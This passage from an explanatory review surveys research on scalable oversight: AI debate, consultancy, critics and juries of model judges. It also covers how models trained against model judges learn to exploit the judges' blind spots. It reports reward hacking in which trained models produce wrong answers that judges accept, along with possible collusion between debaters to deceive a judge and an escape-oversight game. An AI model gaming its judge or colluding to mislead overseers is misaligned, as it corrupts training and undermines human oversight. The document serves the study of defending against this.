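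Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but it did not always beat a judge answering the question alone. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped all but the weakest judge, although every judge did better still when it could read the article. On the text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. More persuasive debaters raised accuracy only slightly, and mainly on the questions with a hidden article.

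Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because they make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. They therefore also looked at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have given anyway. On the questions with a hidden article, that answer was right 88% of the time, and judges in these cases were more accurate overall with a consultant than with a debate.

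That result does not make the consultant safer. With an adviser that is right 88% of the time, the extra persuasiveness in the opening example would raise the judge's accuracy from 86.4% to 89.0%, even though the judge would accept 70% of the wrong advice instead of 40%. Kenton and colleagues saw the same weakness in their judges, which found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent challenged the chosen answer, judges were much better at noticing when it was wrong, but somewhat worse at accepting it when it was right. That may be a worthwhile exchange in training, because a model is rewarded when the judge accepts its wrong answer.

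### Rebuttal, or just hearing both sides?

In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, and each debater can attack the other's case. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated these two effects. They used the hidden stories again and trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to win two-turn debates. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that side. They trained a second copy to persuade the judge as a consultant.

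The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts. Without that training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. The table shows the judge's accuracy in four set-ups, averaged over different stages of the persuaders' training.

| What the judge reads | Judge correct (%) |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68 |
| A consultant for each answer, in separate sessions, with the scores combined | 72 |
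| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75 |
| A debate | 77 |

Hearing both sides, without any rebuttal, accounted for seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate. The other two points may not come from rebuttal either, since the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not. Judges were just as accurate in debates with only one turn, where neither side could respond to the other. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three.

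These results suggest that debate succeeded in early experiments more because it gave judges balanced evidence than because it exposed lies, as Irving and colleagues had argued it would. Rebuttal could still be useful, since an eight-billion-parameter model may be bad at it, and a judge that cannot read the story may be unable to tell whether a rebuttal is fair.

Training against an opponent changed how the models argued. The judge was 4 points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters at the start of training, while training the consultants did not improve its accuracy. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. The consultants seemed to quote less as training went on, and almost everything they quoted in their second speech was already quoted in their first.

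Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98 between their win rates. The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that some of what the consultants learned worked only on the judge they were trained with.

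## Does debate help when the judge is a weaker model?

The clearest early gains from debate came from experiments that hid a text from the judge. In ordinary use, a model judge can usually see the whole problem and would often give an answer before reading any argument. Debate then helps only if it corrects more of the judge's errors than it causes.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' answers before and after a debate. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, covering ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the false one was that the policy only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5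 each argued for one of the statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

Human judges without expertise in the topics made 507 decisions across five versions of the experiment, and eight model judges made more than 75,000. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed, so the debates had many errors to correct.

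### People improved, but most models did not

The table shows accuracy for judges who decided alone. The models in it had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before the debate (%) | Right after the debate (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 0.068 |
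| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | below 0.01 |

Consultancy did not help either kind of judge. People's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% when a single adviser argued for one of the statements, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

The human result is less impressive than a gain of 16 points suggests. People started almost nine points below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen by that much if the debate had only confused them into guessing. People in the consultancy condition started at about 50%, so guessing would not have raised their accuracy. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

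Starting accuracy matters for models too, because a judge that is usually right has few errors to correct and many correct answers to lose. If a is the judge's accuracy before the debate, c the share of its errors that it corrects and h the share of its correct answers that it abandons, then:

accuracy after the debate = a × (1 − h) + (1 − a) × c

The same response to debate can raise one judge's accuracy and lower another's, depending on how accurate each was beforehand. If debate led every judge to correct 42% of its errors and abandon 20% of its correct answers, a judge that started at 41.3% accuracy would rise to about 58%, as people did. A judge that started at 85.3% would fall to about 74%, which is lower than Claude Sonnet 4's actual result.

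If improvement is measured instead by the percentage reduction in errors, GPT-5.2 improved more than people did, with debates reducing its errors by 37% and theirs by 28%. But starting accuracy can't explain why GPT-5.2's accuracy rose while Claude Sonnet 4's fell, since both started at about 85%.

Carro and colleagues also lowered the models' starting accuracy by telling them to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. The five larger models then started between 50% and 54%. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 9.9 points and GPT-4o's by 7.1, but the other three models' accuracy changed by less than two points. When Claude Sonnet 4 held the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debates. Lowering the starting accuracy therefore let some models benefit from debate but did not make them all respond as people had.

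These assigned beliefs are a poor substitute for real ones. The model was told to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise its view if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction, even if it knew the right answer.

The researchers suggest that debate works best when the debater is moderately stronger than the judge. If so, Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in strength to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit, and small open models may be too weak to assess Opus's arguments. However, human judges did benefit, even though the gap between debater and judge was presumably largest for them. The researchers didn't vary this gap directly and call their explanation tentative.

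After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a different claim, to test whether they had learned something general about the topic. These people were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the evidence is weak.

### When one adviser is right or wrong

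Debate can protect a judge from a bad adviser without making the judge more accurate than it would be alone. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) compared debate with consultancy on 121 true or false claims about COVID-19. GPT-4o argued and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, but the judges could not read the sources.

When a single adviser correctly challenged a wrong answer, people corrected it 74.7% of the time, but they also abandoned a correct answer 50.7% of the time when the adviser wrongly challenged it. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Part of this difference may come from who took part, because the researchers ran the debates second and invited back people who had given thoughtful answers in the single-adviser sessions.

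The model judges, GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, also became more accurate with a correct adviser and much less accurate with a wrong one. Strong advisers influenced GPT-4o more than weak ones did, but both influenced Qwen2.5-7B about equally. Debate made both judges' accuracy more stable, although GPT-4o's accuracy still depended on whether the correct debater spoke first.

As the judge, Qwen2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time with debate, 19 points more than with consultancy, where it heard from a single adviser. But debate only sometimes made it more accurate than it was with no help, so the 19-point advantage mainly shows how badly the single adviser misled it.

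The most accurate judges were instances of GPT-4o prompted to play the human participants, with their ages, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. They were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew which person the judge was playing, and 77.3% when they did not. GPT-4o without a role was right 69.8% of the time. These roles contain no information about whether a claim is true, so changing a judge's prompt may affect its accuracy about as much as changing the oversight method.

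### Would a jury be harder to fool?

A debater can exploit an error that a judge makes consistently. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, identifies such errors in human judges as a weak point of debate. One possible remedy is to use several judges who make different errors.

Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges and 87% with seven. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right 70% of the time however many judges there are, and an argument that fools one judge fools them all. Seven copies of one model are likely to be closer to the second case.

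In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make a theoretical case for diverse juries. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper argues that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury could reduce this risk, but that a larger jury will not help if its members share a bias. The paper addresses the worst case, in which debaters look for claims the judges get wrong. Carro and colleagues assigned debaters a fixed set of statements, which tests only how juries perform on average.

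In those tests, combining people's votes gave the highest human accuracy. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after them. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Weighting can help because confident people were more often right. After the debates, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time.

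Voting itself probably added little. The researchers calculated these results by regrouping people from conditions where individuals were already right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so weighted voting raised accuracy by only about four percentage points. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not make them more accurate.

The model panels had three or seven members, and the researchers gave each member a true or false belief about the topic. In half of the panels, the members with the false belief outnumbered the others by one, which made this a severe test. No method of combining the members' answers made the panels significantly more accurate than they had been before the debate. This result is weak evidence about panels whose members form their own views.

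Discussion among the models mostly produced conformity. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When panels had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because some panels with a correct majority eventually agreed on the wrong answer.

The next table shows how often judges in the minority changed sides during the discussion.

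| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a correct answer (%) | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8 | 17.7 |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5 | 8.6 |
| Three members, mixed models | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| Seven members, mixed models | 11.1 | 27.8 |

In the uniform panels, judges who were right gave in more often than judges who were wrong, even though they had reported more confidence in their answers. Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong positions may have been more persuasive, or that models followed instructions more firmly when told to hold a false belief. If the second explanation is correct, the result is not evidence about the strength of the arguments.

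Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern, and the difference from uniform panels was statistically significant for panels of seven. The debate first lowered these panels' accuracy from 61.3% to 58.3%, and discussion then raised it to 64.3%, for a net gain of only three points. The mixed panels also had members with different demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing models. The results give limited support for diverse juries and suggest that extra copies of the same judge are a poor use of money.

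### A critic whose objections the judge can check

Elasky and colleagues used two sets of tasks where a judge can test what it reads. The first was 976 programming problems, whose solutions had to pass hidden tests. The second was the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from a few grids of coloured squares and applies it to a new grid.

A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution. Another copy of that model, the critic, stated whether it agreed, and both then made two speeches. A weaker model, the judge, saw the problem, the solution and the speeches, and decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended the same solution without a critic. Nobody told either side what to believe, so the proposer was not defending an answer it thought was wrong.

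The researchers didn't use ordinary accuracy, because a judge that accepts everything scores well when most solutions are correct. They calculated an F1 score for each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", and averaged them:

F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m)

Here h is how often the judge rightly gave that verdict, f is how often it wrongly gave it, and m is how often it should have given it but did not. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 score is 140/170, or 0.82, for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its average F1 score is 0.41.

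The table shows how much debate improved this average over consultancy, in points out of 100. The debater's lead is the difference between the shares of problems that the two models could each solve alone. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the solution itself, for example by tracing what a program does with a particular input.

| Task | Debater and judge | Debater's lead (points) | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy (%) | Judge checked, debate (%) |
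|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 31.7 | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 8.5 | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 8.7 | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 13.2 | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, which is the improvement that matters most for training, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In the other two pairings, any benefit was probably smaller than 3 to 5 points.

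The debater's lead in solving the code problems was almost the same for the larger Qwen pairing, which gained 14 points, and the gpt-oss pairing, which gained almost nothing. That lead therefore does not explain the difference in gains. Elasky and colleagues propose two more specific conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the criticism instead of repeating it.

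Both parts held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. In those two, the critics were no better than the judges at spotting wrong solutions, and adding a critic made the judges do less checking of their own. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts with a consultant, but in only 31% of those in a debate. A critic can therefore weaken oversight if the judge starts to summarise the disagreement instead of examining the solution.

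Five pairings are too few to establish the condition. Its two parts were always both met or both unmet, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairings also included the most capable models, so some other ability could explain the result. But a developer can measure both parts on problems with known answers before relying on a critic.

The size of the gain also depends on how good the judge is without a critic. For the code problems, the judge's prompt included an instruction to distrust the proposer's defence of its solution. Without this and similar instructions, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, did better with a consultant, and the advantage of debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Keeping the original instructions but using Qwen3.5-122B as the judge cut the advantage to 3.3 points. The scores with debate barely changed in either case.

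The critic's opening position and reasons gave most of the benefit. Removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings, so a developer could use a single critique instead of a full debate. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not help on the code problems, which suggests that the independent check mattered more than the extra text.

In the successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic was within three points of the critic's own, so the judge gained about as much as it would have by copying the critic's verdict. Copying would be simpler, but it would not protect against a mistaken or dishonest critic. Nobody instructed these critics to mislead, so the experiment does not show whether the judges' checking would have caught a false objection.

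### What happens as the capability gap grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. They gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. Elo ratings come from chess and predict the chance of winning from the difference between two players:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_system − E_overseer) / 400))

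An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half of the games, and one rated 400 points lower wins one in eleven. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general capability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers.

In debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges had higher ratings, but more capable debaters did not. Engels and colleagues expected this because the same model argues both sides, so a stronger model improves both the case for the truth and the case against it. The pattern was similar on two of the three other sets of questions. On the third, ratings mostly didn't change with capability for either role. If the main pattern holds generally, the judge's ability matters more than the debaters'.

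The researchers also estimated how well a chain of overseers would work. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 90% of the time succeed together only 73% of the time. They calculated the best number of steps for a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer:

| Game | Overall chance of success (%) |
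|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7 |
| Finding a hidden traitor in the party game Mafia | 13.5 |
| Detecting a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0 |
| Stopping a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4 |

The estimates fall further for stronger systems. Debate has the highest, at 51.7%, partly because of how it is scored. A judge that guesses between two sides is right half the time, so this is barely better than chance. The calculation also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but two advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

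### Letting the advisers agree

If weak judges struggle to decide between strong models that disagree, the models could try to resolve their disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions where two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. Over up to five turns, the models looked for the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. In the debates, by contrast, both had to keep defending their original answers.

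The judges were the small models GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Basis for the final answer | Right (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
| Judge reads a debate | 49.2 |
| Judge reads both advisers' separate arguments | 57.0 |
| Judge reads an attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1 |
| Always choosing the stronger adviser's first answer | 64.6 |

After a debate, the judges chose between the two answers about as accurately as if they had guessed. They did better when they read the advisers' arguments separately, so the exchange of rebuttals seems to have made these judges less accurate.

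Having the advisers resolve their disagreement worked better than debate in ten of twelve combinations of advisers, judge and question set. But the judge contributed almost nothing, because the advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their answer in 605 of 607. The method is therefore mainly a way for two strong models to choose an answer, and on average it did slightly worse than always trusting the stronger one. One pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, did 2.7 points better than its stronger model alone.

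With stronger judges, the method lost its advantage over debate and did about three points worse. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are honest. They acknowledge that two models can agree on a wrong answer, which is more dangerous when the judge almost always accepts the answer the models share. The method may help developers get better answers from models they already trust, but it provides little oversight of models that might mislead.

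*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and bases acceptance only on checks the judge carries out itself. For example, a model might claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and the judge tests one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails at least 1/J of the time, however persuasive the model is. The judge accepts the claim once enough checks have passed. The guarantee requires a task that can be divided into such checks and a known limit on the judge's errors in them. When models played both roles on difficult science questions, the answers the judge accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

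### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because studies compare debate with different baselines. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 79.0% of the time after a debate and 76.6% after consultancy, but it was more accurate alone than after either. The large advantage of debate for Qwen2.5-7B on COVID-19 claims is also an advantage over consultancy. The larger Qwen pairing provides much better evidence that debate helped, because on code problems debate beat both consultancy and a judge that saw only the solution.

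Whether the judge can use the debaters' arguments also depends on the task. A judge can trace a program on an input that a critic predicts will break it, and it can test a proposed rule against the grids in a puzzle. But it can check a debater's statement about aviation policy in the 1970s only against its own memory. People without that knowledge could learn something from the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 usually had the right answer already, so the debates mostly gave it a well-argued case for the wrong one.

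Judges use the same kind of material differently, as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 did. On code and puzzles, checking seems to explain much of the difference. Carro and colleagues did not measure how their judges reached their verdicts, so it is unknown whether checking also explains the results on factual claims.

The protocol matters because it determines whether models choose their own positions. A critic's position is evidence about the right answer if the critic is free to agree, whereas a debater's is not if researchers assigned it. If a critic is right 85% of the time, a judge can reach 85% accuracy by following it without understanding the argument. The same is true of advisers who are free to change their answers. This probably explains part of the success of both methods with weak judges, and that part would disappear if the critic or the advisers tried to mislead the judge.

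## What happens when a model is trained to convince a model judge?

If a developer only reads a judge's verdicts, a persuasive wrong answer costs one bad grade. If the developer uses the verdicts as training rewards, the mistake also changes the model that wrote the answer. Reinforcement learning against a model judge repeats four steps:

1. The model in training writes several different answers to the same problem.
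2. The judge scores each answer.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.
4. The adjusted model moves on to new problems, and the process starts again.

A common algorithm of this kind, GRPO, calculates how far each answer stands out from its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

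Suppose the model writes eight answers and the judge accepts two of them, one right and one wrong. Both get an advantage of 1.62, so the algorithm makes both more likely. It can't treat them differently, because the judge's verdict is its only information about which answers are correct. This can happen without the model knowing that a judge exists or intending to persuade anyone.

A model trained repeatedly on a judge's verdicts learns to make the kinds of mistakes that the judge misses. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers with a mistake it usually notices and 60% of those with a mistake it often misses. If the model's wrong answers are split evenly between the two kinds, the judge's false positive rate is 35%. If training keeps only the accepted answers and teaches the model to write more like them, six in seven of its wrong answers will be of the second kind after one round,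 and the false positive rate will be 53%. After another round it will be 59%. The rate rises even though the judge hasn't changed, because the model mostly stops making the mistakes that the judge would have caught.

Training a model to convince a judge also makes right answers more common if the model can learn to produce them. On difficult problems, that may be much harder than learning to write wrong answers that the judge accepts.

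### Which errors does a model learn to exploit?

Training can reinforce an error only if the model makes it and the judge then accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two rates:

rewarded errors per step = answers per step × share with the error × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, an error that appears in 4% of answers and passes the judge 30% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. An error that appears in 0.3% of answers and passes 90% of the time is rewarded less than once per step on average. The model should learn the first error sooner, even though the judge is three times as likely to accept the second when it appears.

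To test this, Lyu and colleagues taught a small model to give various kinds of empty answers at different rates, then trained it against several judges. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, it started with the kind of empty answer that had the highest product of its initial rate and the judge's acceptance rate. This was also the kind that the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs.

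The exploitation occurred only on hard problems. A wrong answer that the judge accepts gets a larger advantage when most of the other answers in its group fail. The advantage is 1.62 if the judge accepts two of eight answers, but only 0.35 if it accepts seven. The original model almost never gave empty answers, and without the extra teaching it did not learn to exploit the judge in 300 steps. Plausible wrong solutions are much more common than empty answers, so a model has far more chances to learn to exploit a judge that accepts them.

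Errors do less damage when the model cannot exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, concludes that such errors behave much like random noise. It also cites evidence that judges that were 81% accurate or less left the trained model worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Models can also adapt to unfair rejections. In one case from the review, a checker rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

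### School mathematics with a fixed judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One had 0.5 billion parameters and initially solved 33% of 200 test problems; the other had 1.5 billion and solved 61%. Eight other models served as judges, in twelve pairings of trained model and judge. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer. It then answered "yes" or "no", without reasoning first, to whether the solution's final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes". The judges did not change during training.

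With the 0.5B model and a 3B Qwen judge, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The table shows eight of the pairings, before training and after 150 steps. The judge's AUC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the fooled fraction, Wang's measure of how much training has reduced the judge's ability to reject wrong answers.

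| Judge | Trained model | Judge's AUC at the start | Answers correct (%) | Answers accepted (%) | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 33 → 9 | 68 → 100 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 61 → 43 | 78 → 99 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 33 → 25 | 57 → 91 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 61 → 59 | 69 → 90 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 | 0.37 |
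| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 61 → 61 | 66 → 78 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 33 → 30 | 60 → 88 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 33 → 21 | 59 → 94 | 0.85 |

The formula for the fooled fraction is:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

Here FPR₀ is the judge's false positive rate before training and FPR is its rate later on. If the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than it did at the start, h is 0. If it accepts all of them, h is 1. For the 0.5B model and the 3B judge, the false positive rate rose from 0.265 to 0.86:

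h = (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265) = 0.595 / 0.735 ≈ 0.81

(The table gives 0.82 because Wang averaged h over separate runs.) Dividing by 1 − FPR₀ lets us compare judges with different initial false positive rates. With the 1.5B model and the 1.5B judge, the false positive rate rose by less, from 0.555 to 0.98, but this was nearly the largest increase possible, so h was about 0.96.

Most of the wrong answers that passed looked like ordinary solutions. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B model correctly gave Peter 8 pictures and Quincy 28, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge, which had the highest AUC of the eight judges, gave this solution a reward of 0.82 out of 1.

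In a sample of 220 such answers, 127 first went wrong in the plan (for example, by leaving out a step), 54 in the arithmetic, and 28 by misreading the problem. These answers were usually shorter than the wrong answers that judges rejected, so length did not explain their success. The model already wrote short, fluent wrong solutions before training, and judges accepted some of them, so training mainly made an existing kind of error more common.

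To check whether the judges were responsible for the lack of progress, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The 1.5B model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so it could learn this way when the reward was right. The 0.5B model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the judges isn't evidence that they were the cause. The judges are a better explanation for its drop in accuracy, because the model still solved 32% of the test problems after 150 steps with true answers as the reward, compared with 25% under the 3B judge and 9% under the 1.5B judge.

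A developer could easily mistake these runs for successful ones. With the 3B judge, the accuracy of the 0.5B model's answers during training rose from 24% to a peak of 39%. Wang attributes most of this rise to the model varying its answers less, so that more of them matched the answer it was already most likely to give. The accuracy of its most likely answers barely changed.

### Judge quality or capability gap?

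Wang found evidence against the idea that the capability gap between judge and trained model determines how fast judge hacking proceeds. If it did, a judge with a larger lead should be harder to exploit. Wang compared the 0.5B model under the 3B judge with the 1.5B model under the 7B judge. The 3B judge had the larger lead, both in size and in skill at the task, but its fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge, and levelled off at 0.82 rather than 0.41. A second comparison gave a similar result.

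Across all twelve pairings, judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69). The fooled fraction's correlation with the judge's lead was only −0.30, which could be chance. Larger judges did better within each model family, but size was a poor guide across families. The three judges in the table with 7 or 8 billion parameters had final fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the same trained model. This suggests developers should choose a judge by testing how well it distinguishes right from wrong answers written by the model they plan to train.

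Twelve pairings are too few to settle the question, and the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and that judge could solve the problems about as well as the model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges clearly weaker than the model in training. Such judges are the main concern in scalable oversight, and they are the case where Engels and colleagues expect the gap to matter. The judges also had no chance to reason, and all the problems came from one fairly easy set.

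### Would other judges notice?

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* suggests that adding other judges to catch what the first one misses offers limited protection. In the experiment, a Qwen3 model was trained on its own verdicts about GSM8K answers, with little room to write out its reasoning. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also became more likely to accept its wrong answers, with Llama's rate rising from 48% to 57% and Gemma's from 76% to 92%. When three judges from different families all had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong answers still passed after training, up from 44% before.

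*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a similar problem when judges reject correct answers. If the rejections follow a pattern, the trained model learns to refuse in those cases, and a jury does not remove the problem if its members reject the same answers. However, errors do not always transfer between judges. In Wang's experiment, wrong answers that had passed the 1.5B Qwen judge rarely misled a Llama judge, while those that had passed the stronger Qwen judges sometimes did.

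The possible damage also depends on how often the trained model is right:

acceptance rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

A model's acceptance rate can exceed its accuracy by up to 80 percentage points if its accuracy is 20%, but by at most 10 points if its accuracy is 90%. When the Qwen3 model could write out its reasoning, its accuracy was about 84% and the difference was only 8.6 points. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the model mostly fails, as Lyu and colleagues also found.

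Making the judge commit to its own answer before it assessed the model's worked much better than adding judges. The judge's false positive rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Training with this judge also prevented the hacking. But the judge must be able to solve the problem, which a weak judge of a stronger model may not be able to do. The method also requires answers that can be compared exactly, so it doesn't work for long reports.

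### A critic in the training loop

Debate offers a way to help a judge that cannot solve the problem itself. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether a critic could prevent judge hacking during training. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to write a solution as the solver and, under separate instructions, a short response to that solution as the critic. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training and could solve about 67% of the problems alone. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

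The judge read the problem, the solution and the criticism, then decided whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times for each exchange. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts that accepted its solution, and the critic's was the share that rejected it. If six of the eight verdicts accepted the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Small penalties discouraged overlong criticisms.

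The solver chose its own answer, unlike the debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained. The researchers studying the solver mainly wanted to know whether its answers improved, not whether the judge became more accurate.

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the solver without a critic, and also with the true answers as the reward. The table shows the highest accuracy on problems outside the training set.

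| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6 |
| Judge also reads a criticism | 74.7 |
| True answers | 77.3 |

The critic recovered 45% of the difference between the judge alone and the true answers:

share recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The gain is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that training with a critic had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

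### Why a stable judge matters more than the peak

Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak.

The researchers could see the peak only because they had the true answers. A developer who uses a model judge for open-ended work usually has no such answers, so the rising reward would look like progress and the developer would not know when to stop training. A high peak is of little use if the developer trains far past it, unless the method stays near that peak as training continues.

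To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

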